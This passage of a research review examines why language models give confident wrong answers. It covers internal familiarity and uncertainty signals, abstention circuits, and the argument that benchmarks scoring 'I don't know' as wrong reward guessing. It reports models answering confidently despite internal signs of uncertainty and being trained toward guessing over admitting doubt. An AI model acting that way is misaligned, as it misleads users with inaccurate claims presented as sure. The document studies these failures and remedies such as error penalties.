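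### A familiar name is not an answerable question

A question names an entity $e$ and asks about a relation $r$, such as a person's birthplace. Whether the model can answer depends on both. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model decides from the familiarity of the name alone:

$$\text{answer if } F(e) > \theta$$

Here $F(e)$ is how familiar the name is and $\theta$ is a threshold. Because $r$ doesn't appear in the rule, every question about the same entity gets the same decision.

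A threshold for how familiar a name is works when the model can recall everything about a person or nothing at all. But suppose it can recall six of ten facts about someone. If the name passes the threshold, the model gives four wrong answers without any warning, and if it doesn't, the model withholds six right ones. Raising the threshold prevents some wrong answers but withholds more right ones, and lowering it does the reverse.

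Real models may not follow such a simple rule, since the known-answer features in Claude could also depend on what the question asks. But in practice, a model's familiarity with a subject does not always match the accuracy of its answers. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters to say in one sentence who various famous, obscure and invented athletes were. Using the models' internal activity before they answered, a linear classifier could tell the famous athletes from the invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model.

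The smallest model's recognition of famous athletes' names was already near its ceiling, yet under strict grading it described none of the 42 athletes correctly in all five attempts. The largest model did so for only 19. Under a more lenient standard, these numbers rose to 6 and 33. Distinguishing right from wrong answers about the athletes was much harder than recognising their names, and no internal measure did it consistently across the four models.

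The same gap could explain confident errors on the other kinds of question in this report.

| Kind of question | Example | What is familiar | What the model also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | Which line comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave"? | The quoted line | A link from that line to the one before it |
| Two-hop | What is the capital of the state that contains Chicago? | Chicago | The capital, looked up after identifying Illinois |
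| Half-known name | Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Karpathy | A paper he wrote |

Only the last row has direct support from an experiment on these features, and that experiment traced a single error. The other two rows are inferences.

Reading "A is B" many times could make B familiar enough that the model no longer refuses questions about it, even though it still can't answer the reverse question. If B is a rare name, such as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the model may still refuse to answer a question about a fact it has encoded, which is safer but still a failure of recall.

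In a two-hop question, checking whether the model recognises the names in the question can't show whether the second look-up will succeed. Recognising the intermediate answer, such as Illinois, wouldn't be enough either, because a model can know both facts and still fail to combine them. The model would need a separate signal that the second look-up had returned nothing useful.

Researchers could test both inferences by measuring the known-answer features on direct and reverse versions of the same fact, and on two-hop questions that a model gets wrong despite having stored both facts. If the features are equally active for right and wrong answers, the familiar name is probably suppressing the refusal. If they are less active for wrong answers, the model has some internal signal that its answer may be wrong but answers anyway.

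### Relations that make guessing easy

Models often answer questions about unfamiliar names too, and more often for some relations than for others. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) invented subjects such as landmarks, stars and companies, 200 for each of 15 relations, and asked four models with seven or eight billion parameters about them. The right response is to decline, since the subjects don't exist, but when asked which country the invented Tedoso Hall is in, a model answered "United States".

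Lu and colleagues suspected that models guess more when one simple formula leads from any subject to a plausible answer. To measure this for each relation, they used real examples to fit a linear map from the subject's vector $s$ to the answer's vector $o$:

$$\hat{o} = W s + b$$

On examples they had set aside, they then calculated how much closer the prediction was to the right answer than the subject's own vector was:

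$$\Delta\cos = \text{average of } \left[\cos(\hat{o}, o) - \cos(s, o)\right]$$

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The score was 0.94 for the country of a landmark, 0.92 for the constellation of a star and 0.62 for the chief executive of a company.

In all four models, relations with higher scores produced more invented answers and fewer refusals. The correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. It was 0.90 in a model with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 in one with 123 billion.

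A map fitted in this way sends the average subject to the average answer, which suggests what the formula would give for a subject the model knows nothing about. If the vector for "Tedoso Hall" encodes little beyond "landmark", the map would return something close to an average country, and a common country could then score highly. If the question asked for a chief executive instead, the map would return an average of many chief executives, which matches no particular person, so no name would stand out.

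This mechanism remains a hypothesis because the evidence is correlational. Each correlation rests on only 15 relations, so an observed correlation of 0.58 could reflect a true one anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.84. Countries and constellations are also easier to guess because there are few of them. Lu and colleagues found that linearity still predicted invented answers after controlling for how concentrated the possible answers were, but they couldn't fully separate the two effects. A stronger test would change the linear structure inside a model and see whether the model guesses less.

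When the models answered questions about real subjects, they were more accurate on the more linear relations. The linear structure that helps a model answer correctly may also help it produce a plausible answer when it has no stored facts about the subject.

### The margin between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the choice between answering and abstaining directly. They divided the vocabulary into tokens that begin an abstention, such as those that open "Don't know", and all other tokens. Just before the model writes anything, they subtract the score of the top abstention token from the score of the top answer token:

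$$\Delta(x) = z_{\text{answer}}(x) - z_{\text{abstain}}(x)$$

A positive margin means the model favours answering over abstaining. On one question that Qwen 3.5 4B should have declined to answer, the margin was +3.25, so the best answer token was about 26 times as probable as the best abstention token. Across models, the sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or abstained in its full reply in 97.6% of cases.

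The study covered ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It used three kinds of unanswerable questions, each from a different test: questions with no definitive answer, questions about passages that didn't contain the answer, and multi-hop questions with one of the needed documents missing. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, and it did better than chance in all 30 combinations of model and test. But the models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

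Each layer adds its updates to the same vector, so the margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads and MLPs. Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components that matter most by learning which ones they could switch off. The result, which they call the Commit-Abstain Circuit, contained 2 to 12% of the components, depending on the model.

The components that favoured answering were more concentrated in the earlier layers, and those that favoured abstaining came later. Up to about 80% of the way through the network, their combined effect favoured answering whether or not the model went on to abstain. It then dropped sharply when the model abstained correctly. When the model wrongly answered, the combined effect kept rising for longer and then fell too little to reverse the decision.

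Switching off the abstention components flipped 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way, so these components prevent some answers. But switching off the components that favour answering also made models answer more, flipping 31.7% of decisions to answering and 3.4% to abstaining. It also made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. These early components therefore carry much of the information about which questions the model should answer, as well as favouring answers.

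Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold reduced wrongful answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but it raised needless abstentions on answerable ones from 32% to 42%. The late signal is too weak in some cases, but strengthening it everywhere mostly replaces one kind of error with the other. A small classifier given the components separately raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81% and cut needless abstentions to 13%, so the components contain information that the model loses when it adds them together.

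These results cover only part of the problem because Nguyen and colleagues excluded wrong answers to answerable questions, including every failed attempt to recall an encoded fact. The wording of a question may also show that it has no definitive answer, whereas "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" looks like any other factual question.

The first token also doesn't always determine whether the model refuses. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found a direction in the internal state of Qwen3 1.7B that controls refusal openings. Pushing the state along this direction could make the reply to almost any wrongly answered question open like a refusal, but only about a third of these replies became real refusals, and the rest went back to answering. Forcing the opening words without changing the internal state worked equally well. Pushing the opposite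 way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left right answers unchanged, so the direction controls how the reply begins rather than what the model can recall.

### A judgement that new facts disturb

A model can also judge whether it can answer before it tries. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked models "Can you answer this question correctly?" and measured the relative probability of "yes":

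$$J = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

The term "feeling of knowing" comes from psychology, where it means a person's sense that they could recall something. Fu and colleagues use the term only for the model's judgement and don't suggest that the model feels anything.

To find where this judgement forms, researchers disrupted the vector for the question's subject, then restored the model's original state one layer at a time and checked whether the judgement recovered. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, it recovered best when they restored layers about two-thirds of the way through. Earlier research had used the same method on factual recall and found that restoring layers about a third of the way through had the strongest effect. The exact gap is uncertain because the studies used different models, but the comparison suggests that the judgement comes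 after much of the recall, so it could reflect what the model has retrieved as well as how familiar the name is.

The researchers next trained seven models on new facts. All seven became more accurate, but six became worse at telling apart the questions they could and couldn't answer. The table shows the AUROC of these judgements, including after a further round of training in which the models practised judging themselves.

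| Model | Accuracy before and after new facts | AUROC before | AUROC after new facts | AUROC after judgement training as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39% → 51% | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% → 60% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66% → 72% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% → 72% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
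| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Most of the drops are small, and the two smallest models had almost no useful judgement to begin with. The exception is Qwen2.5 3B, whose judgement fell nearly to chance. In a separate experiment on trivia questions, Qwen2.5 7B's AUROC on the questions it had just learned also fell sharply, from 0.70 to 0.46, so it was slightly more likely to say "yes" to questions it got wrong than to those it got right.

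After learning new facts, some models said they couldn't answer questions that they then answered correctly, while larger Qwen models tended to say they could answer questions that they then got wrong. A model evidently learns to judge what it can answer separately from learning the facts, so developers who add facts may need to retrain that judgement.

The last column suggests that the models contained information about their own limits that their judgements didn't reflect before the extra training, though that training may also have taught them which kinds of question are hard. The prompt also asks for the judgement explicitly. When a user simply asks a question, the model may not make such a judgement or act on it.

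### Is the warning missing or ignored?

A model may give a confident wrong answer because it has no internal signal that recall has failed, or because it has one that doesn't affect the reply. The difference matters for training because a model can't learn to abstain selectively without a signal that distinguishes failed recall from successful recall.

The best evidence for a missing signal comes from questions about familiar subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly says Barack Obama studied in Chicago and might also say, wrongly, that he was born there. Both answers draw on the same association between Obama and Chicago, so they may look alike inside the network.

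To find such errors, the researchers stopped the model from reading the subject's name when it was about to answer. If the answer's probabilities changed more than they did for a typical correct answer, they classed the error as associated with the subject. Otherwise they classed it as unassociated. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 1,406 | 7,381 |
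| AUROC for telling them from right answers | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Refused after training to refuse this kind of error | 33% | 82% |

Part of this contrast follows from the method, because the researchers chose the associated errors for relying on the subject as much as right answers do. The refusal results are more informative. Training mostly failed to make the model decline the questions that led to associated errors while still answering the ones it got right. This would be expected if the model had little information to distinguish the two.

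These errors made up only 16% of all errors, but they were more common for famous subjects. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, they made up 14% of all answers, and unassociated errors made up 34%. Among those with the fewest, the figures were 1% and 94%. A signal that works well on rare names may therefore miss many of the errors about the people users ask about most.

For unfamiliar names, the evidence suggests that models have an internal signal of unfamiliarity but answer anyway. The four models Brzezinka tested gave 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, refusing twice and hedging once. Yet their internal activity separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. In a small Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues also found a direction associated with uncertainty that distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, among questions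 the model had not refused.

Such signals may reflect only the type of question. Kazei checked this by comparing classifiers that used a model's internal state with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as wording, topic and expected difficulty. For Qwen3 1.7B, the internal state improved predictions of whether an answer would be right by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise. All 147 of the model's refusals were on questions about events after its training cutoff, nearly all of which named a year. It never declined an obscure question about earlier events, though it got two-thirds of them wrong. This model seems to have learned to refuse based on recent dates in the question rather than on whether it has an answer.

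Results differed for Llama 3.2 3B, whose internal state improved the predictions by 21 to 25 points on two sets of trivia questions. Most of that improvement remained when Kazei trained the classifier on one set of questions and tested it on another. Llama 3's training included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and Kazei found no description of a similar stage for Qwen3 or Gemma. That may explain the difference, though the models also differ in many other ways.

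Some models act on their confidence when they have a clear way to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an added option to abstain. The models abstained more often when their confidence had been low, and confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's topic did. The confidence they stated in words also helped predict abstention, even after allowing for the probability they assigned to the answer.

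The researchers also steered one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, and found that it abstained less often when they raised its confidence and more often when they lowered it. The vectors they added were only 1.5 to 6% as long as the model's own vectors, a far smaller proportion than in Ferrando and colleagues' tests. But the researchers had built them by comparing cases in which the model strongly preferred an answer with cases in which abstaining was a close alternative, so they may contain some of the decision to abstain as well as the confidence behind it.

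The researchers also warned the models in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer, and told them to play safe. Users rarely give such instructions. Even with them, Llama 3.1 70B abstained only 4% of the time, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. The experiment shows that several models can use a confidence signal, but it doesn't show that they normally do.

A trace of the right answer is different from a warning that the chosen answer is wrong. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a separate paper from the one of the same name by Sok and colleagues, Ruscio and Thompson looked for the first token of the right answer in the middle layers of models that went on to write something else. They often found it, even when they compared it with other answers of the same type. Strengthening the token in the final layer usually made the model choose it, but most of the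 full answers were still wrong. In such cases the model has partial evidence for the right answer, but the experiment does not show that it detects the conflict with the answer it gives.

Each explanation therefore accounts for some errors. Models usually have a signal that a name is unfamiliar, and whether they decline to answer depends on their training and the prompt. When a familiar subject suggests a plausible wrong answer, the signal is much weaker, and a stricter threshold for answering would also block many right answers. Rewards for guessing could explain why a model answers despite the signal, but not why the signal is missing.

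Failures on reversed and two-hop questions could be either spread errors or errors driven by a familiar association. A spread error leaves a usable sign of failure, at least in the output. An association error, such as answering "Chicago" to the question about the state capital, may look like successful recall inside the model. Cheang and colleagues' method could distinguish the two, but they applied it only to questions about a single fact.

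## How much of this can the grading of tests explain?

A student who doesn't know an answer loses nothing by guessing if the exam scores a blank the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models are in the same position, because most of the tests developers use to compare them score "I don't know" as if it were wrong. They also give a mathematical argument that a calibrated base model must make some errors.

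### Generating an answer and judging one

The mathematical argument links two tasks, writing an answer to a question and judging whether a proposed answer is valid. Any language model can serve as a judge if it accepts an answer whenever its own probability of writing that answer is above a threshold. Kalai and colleagues imagine testing this judge on a mixture in which half the answers are valid ones from the training text and half are errors chosen at random. They prove that

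$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's own answers that are wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") is the judge's error rate. $V_c$ and $E_c$ are the sets of valid and wrong answers to question $c$, with "I don't know" counted as valid. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model writes answers whose probability is above the threshold $1/\min_c |E_c|$ and how often those answers occur in real text.

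A question about one person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose the training distribution always gives the right date.

| Model | Judge's error rate | $\delta$ | Minimum rate of wrong answers | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the right date | 0% | 0 | None | 0% |
| Gives all 365 dates equal probability | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
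| Always says "I don't know" | 50% | 1 | None | 0% |

The guessing model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. Its only error is rejecting the correct date.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts a wrong answer, the model writes that answer often enough to add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's. If the judge rejects a right answer, the model has given that answer too little probability. But a calibrated model must still give its unlikely answers about the same total probability as they have in real text, and since very few of those answers are valid, most of that probability goes to errors.

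In this sense, generating answers is at least as hard as judging them. The reverse doesn't follow, because a model may be able to pick the right answer from a list but not produce it. The bound doesn't depend on why the right answer has a low probability. The training text may have left the fact out, which is the case that the singleton rate estimates, or the network may have stored it in a form that the question doesn't reach.

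The bound guarantees less for reverse questions than it seems to. Pre-training keeps $\delta$ small because a miscalibrated model could lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities. This holds only for prompts like those in the training text, so a model could be badly calibrated on a question form that the text seldom contains.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Binary grading gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore scores $p$ on average. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday scores an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining never maximises the expected score, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. There are finitely many possible answers and one of them is right, so at least one has a probability above zero, and guessing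 it has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a later version of the paper in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini, told to always answer | o4-mini, told to always answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
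| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

When the models get no instruction about scoring, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. If graders deducted a point for each error, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini would score −56.2.

The last two columns show what happened when GPT-5-mini was told to always answer. It attempted 61.7 percentage points more of the questions but got only 5.8 points more right. About 9% of those extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the ones it gave without the instruction. (This is approximate, because some answers may have changed between the two runs.) The two models also have about equal knowledge by this test, and nearly all of the difference in their errors comes from how readily they answer.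 Incentives could produce that kind of difference, but the comparison doesn't show what in their training produced it.

The proof covers abstentions but not hedges, which don't lower the score if the grader looks only at the answer itself. Binary grading is therefore a better explanation for why a model rarely declines to answer than for why its guesses sound so sure. Human ratings may contribute to the confident tone. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers for post-training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones.

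### What the main benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards to see how common binary grading is. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", including the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions.

The exception is WildBench, which grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might get only 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with factual errors could get 5 or 6. Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, but this doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

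The survey shows that popular tests reward guessing, but it doesn't measure how much this affects the finished models. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimise these scores throughout their work, including when they choose data and architectures. That is plausible, but developers have other goals too. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one, and Anthropic has reported a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

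Post-training seems to make models more confident. GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared successive training stages of four open models. Their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9 percentage points on average during preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the answers that someone preferred in a set of comparisons. Accuracy barely changed, and calibration was about as good as before once the probabilities were rescaled.

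But preference optimisation isn't training on test scores, so this result fits a preference for confident answers at least as well as it fits binary grading. Base models also answer readily, before any such training. This habit comes from predicting text in which an answer usually follows a question, though grading may explain why post-training fails to remove it.

### Stating the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should state a confidence target $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right should then answer only if

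$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. The September 2025 version misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67%. The *Nature* version gives 3.

Earlier versions of the American SAT already penalized wrong answers. The proposal would also state the penalty in each question and put penalties into the main benchmarks instead of separate hallucination tests. Stating the penalty matters because different uses call for different penalties. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. If the test doesn't state a penalty, the right level of caution is unclear, and a model only cautious enough for a mild penalty will do badly under a severe one.

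To show how this would change developers' incentives, the 2026 version tests a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers each question twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives average scores on SimpleQA without and with this check.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors cost 1 point, not stated | Errors cost 1 point, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
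| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, even though it helps all four when errors are penalized. Stating the penalty also raised every model's score without the check, so these models can adjust to the rule to some extent, but not enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero without the check and would have done better by never answering.

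Smaller models hardly respond to the stated target. Moon tested 12 versions of the four open models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters, on trivia questions. At a target of 0.75, adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher target should raise abstention or leave it unchanged.

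Moon then gave the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare two numbers. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it exactly. A model that abstains more on a new test may therefore be reacting to the wording rather than the stakes.

Even a model that follows stated confidence targets perfectly would need a sensible default, because users rarely say how sure they want it to be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the 2026 version of their paper.

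### Two questions about one error

When a model confidently gives the wrong name for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, grading mainly helps explain why the model doesn't say that it is unsure, not why the name is wrong. A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining worthwhile, but it doesn't create a link from Pfeiffer to Cruise. Binary grading doesn't discourage that link either, since a right answer to a reverse question earns a full point.

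Kalai and colleagues don't claim that grading causes every error. They also list several sources of error besides facts missing from the text, and two of these could include cases where a model fails to retrieve a fact it has stored.

One cause of errors is a poor model, which either can't represent the pattern or could but hasn't learned it. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" illustrates the first case with a model that predicts each word from only the previous two. The model has to complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Because the last two words are the same, it can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, and must be wrong at least half the time. The paper also compares two DeepSeek models that probably had similar training data. V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while R1, which spells out the word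 before answering, counts letters reliably.

The reversal curse is closer to a failure of learning than a limit of the model's design, since the same network can answer in both directions if it trains on both. Two-hop failures depend more on design, since sharing weights between lower and upper layers let a small model combine facts that an ordinary one could not.

The other source is distribution shift, where a prompt differs from the training text. A question that puts the names in an unfamiliar order may be an example. The 2025 paper mentions the reversal curse only in a list of causes that other researchers have proposed, and does not assign it to these categories.

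Kalai and Vempala point out that a model could avoid some errors by consulting a database of facts, even one built entirely from its own training text. Such a database offers a way to distinguish facts missing from the text from facts the model fails to retrieve. It would return Cruise for the question about Pfeiffer's son and could join two facts through a bridge entity, but it would have no entry for a birthday that the text never gave. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that its training text repeats, and they suggest that other architectures or learning methods might prevent such errors.

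The singleton rate doesn't explain invented references. The 2026 version also attributes these to the network, which stores titles less reliably than a database would. The theory therefore allows for failures of access but doesn't explain how they arise. That explanation has to come from the experiments on word order, layers and interference between facts.

### A confident model under the new rule

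Suppose a model is 90% confident in all its answers, and it is right on 90% of direct questions but only 30% of reverse ones. The target is 0.75, so a wrong answer costs 3 points. The model's confidence is above the target, so it answers the reverse questions and expects to earn $0.9 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6$ points on each. It actually earns

$$0.3 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$$

The model has followed the rule correctly. It loses points because its confidence is wrong for this kind of question, and the stated rule contains no information about that error.

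The next table shows what would help on a test with equal numbers of direct and reverse questions.

| What the model does | Right | Wrong | Score under binary grading | Score at a target of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60% | 40% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Lowers its confidence to 60% on every question | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Abstains on all reverse questions | 45% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
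| Abstains only on the reverse questions it would get wrong | 60% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Recalls reverse facts as well as direct ones | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

In the second row, the model is calibrated on average, since it is right 60% of the time when it answers everything. But 60% is below the target, so better average calibration removes the errors here only by making the model abstain on every question, including the direct ones it would usually get right.

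The grading rule matters most to a developer in the third row, where the model recognises reverse questions and declines to answer them. Declining lowers the binary score from 0.60 to 0.45 but raises the penalised score from −0.60 to 0.30. The last row, where the model retrieves the fact instead of declining, has the best score under both rules.

### Could penalties teach a model to spot these questions?

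A defender of the incentive argument could reasonably reply that if developers used penalties in training as well as in tests, the model would lose 1.8 points on average each time it answered a reverse question. It could then learn to lower its confidence on such questions, or to decline them, even if no one labeled them as reverse questions.

For this to work, the training has to include enough of the questions that the model gets wrong. Suppose the model can't yet tell the two kinds apart, and a share $s$ of the training questions are reverse. Answering everything earns

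$$0.6\,(1-s) - 1.8\,s = 0.6 - 2.4\,s$$

A model that always answers has a positive average score as long as fewer than a quarter of the questions are reverse. With 10% reverse questions, it averages 0.36 points per question, so always answering scores better than always abstaining. With 50%, always abstaining scores better. Moon cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning with an option to abstain collapsed into always abstaining.

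The model can do better than either policy only if something distinguishes the questions it will get wrong from the ones it will get right. The wording alone may not be enough. "Who is her son?" is a reverse question only if the training text named the son first and the mother second, and the model has no record of that order. It would need an internal sign that recall has failed. Such signs exist for many unfamiliar names, but they are weak when a familiar subject suggests a plausible wrong answer. Without such a sign, the penalty can't train the model to abstain only on the questions it would get wrong.

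The model also has to apply what it learns to new facts, wordings and penalties. Moon's attempt to train this into OLMo 3 7B shows how that can fail. The training examples covered when to answer at targets of 0.5 and 0.9, based on the model's own recalibrated estimate that its answer was true. After training, the model answered 31% of questions at a target of 0.5 but only 17% at the easier, untrained target of 0.3. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to over 90%.

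With four targets in the training examples, the model behaved more sensibly, answering 64% of questions at a target of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. At 0.75 it still scored no better than it would have by always abstaining, and adding the line about brevity again made it answer nearly every question. For Qwen2.5 7B, training on only two targets worked better, raising the score at 0.75, a target not used in training, from −0.05 to 0.09.

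These small experiments used one training method, which taught the models by example instead of rewarding and penalising their answers, so they don't show that penalties can't work. Moon also cites a study in which each model was trained for one fixed penalty. At high penalties, these models did better than an external cut-off applied to the model's confidence. None of this work tested reverse questions separately, so we don't know whether a model would learn to doubt itself on them.

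### Does calibration repair a wrong picture of the world?

A more basic objection is that admitting doubt doesn't correct the underlying fault. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026; first appeared December 2025) defines hallucination as inaccurate modelling of the world that shows in a model's output. Its example is a model that operates a web page but has no internal representation of the "Submit" button. If the model is well calibrated, it may say that it is unsure how to complete the task, which avoids a false statement but leaves the form unsubmitted.

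This is right about the limits of calibration, and the example with reverse questions has the same structure. But it doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues, who aim to reduce confident falsehoods, not to make models know more. In their summary for OpenAI, they say that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer a model could find, but that a model can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining. The two groups disagree mostly about which problem should be called hallucination.

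Liu and colleagues also separate errors in the model's picture of the world from errors of incentive, where a model may detect its own uncertainty but has been trained to sound confident. They want to reserve "hallucination" for the first kind. But their formal definition can't distinguish the two, because it depends only on whether the output contains a false claim. A wrong birthday counts as a hallucination whether the model had high confidence in the date or guessed because grading rewarded guesses.

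Failures of recall also don't fit this division well. A model that can name Cruise's mother but not Pfeiffer's son has an accurate picture of the fact in one direction and none in the other. Calling its picture simply "wrong" hides the difference between a fact that needs more training text and one the model can already produce when asked differently.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Some evidence shows that grading doesn't create the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues found that Llama-1 base models, which had no post-training, were better at naming people's parents than at naming their children. But the experiment measured only accuracy, not whether the models expressed doubt. No published study appears to have compared base and post-trained versions of a model on both accuracy and expressed doubt, using the same reverse questions.

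Released models are not ideal for this, because a base model and its chatbot version differ in much more than how anyone graded them. A cleaner test would start with one base model and teach it invented facts in a single order. Researchers would then post-train two copies on the same general questions, one with binary rewards and one with penalties for errors, keeping the invented facts out of this stage. If failed access explains the wrong answers and grading explains the silence, the results on reverse questions should look like this:

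| | Base model | Binary rewards | Penalties for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when it must answer | Low | Low | Low |
| Wrong answers without warning when it may abstain | Many | Many | Fewer |

The base model would need a few examples of "I don't know" in its prompt, because without them it might never abstain, regardless of its confidence. The researchers would also have to ask direct questions about the same facts. If the penalised copy abstained just as often on the direct questions, it would have learned general caution rather than how to recognise failed recall.

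Other outcomes would count against this division of causes. If accuracy on reverse questions rose in the penalised copy even when it had to answer, the way developers reward a model would affect recall as well as honesty about its limits. If confident errors fell on questions about unknown people but not on reverse questions, penalties would work only where the model already has a sign that information is missing. Recording the probability each copy assigns to the right name would help to interpret either result, because it could show the link strengthening before the model's answers change.

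## What helps a model reach the fact or admit doubt?

Training on reversed text can give a model a link it lacks, but developers can't retrain it for every unusual way of asking about a fact. An easier option is thinking, in which the model writes intermediate text before its final answer. This helps even with single-fact questions, which don't seem to need reasoning.

### What thinking recovers

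*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tested 13 models on WikiProfile with thinking off and on. In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, but only 5 to 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest:

| Encoded facts | Gain on the easier kind | Gain on the harder kind | Gap without thinking | Gap with thinking |
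|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct and reverse questions | 12 points | 19 points | 9 points | 2 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro, popular and rare facts | 11 points | 20 points | 21 points | 12.5 points |

GPT-5's gains raise both of its success rates above 90%. Rates that high leave little room for a gap between them, which explains part of the narrowing. Even with thinking, the strongest models failed to recall 11 to 12% of the facts.

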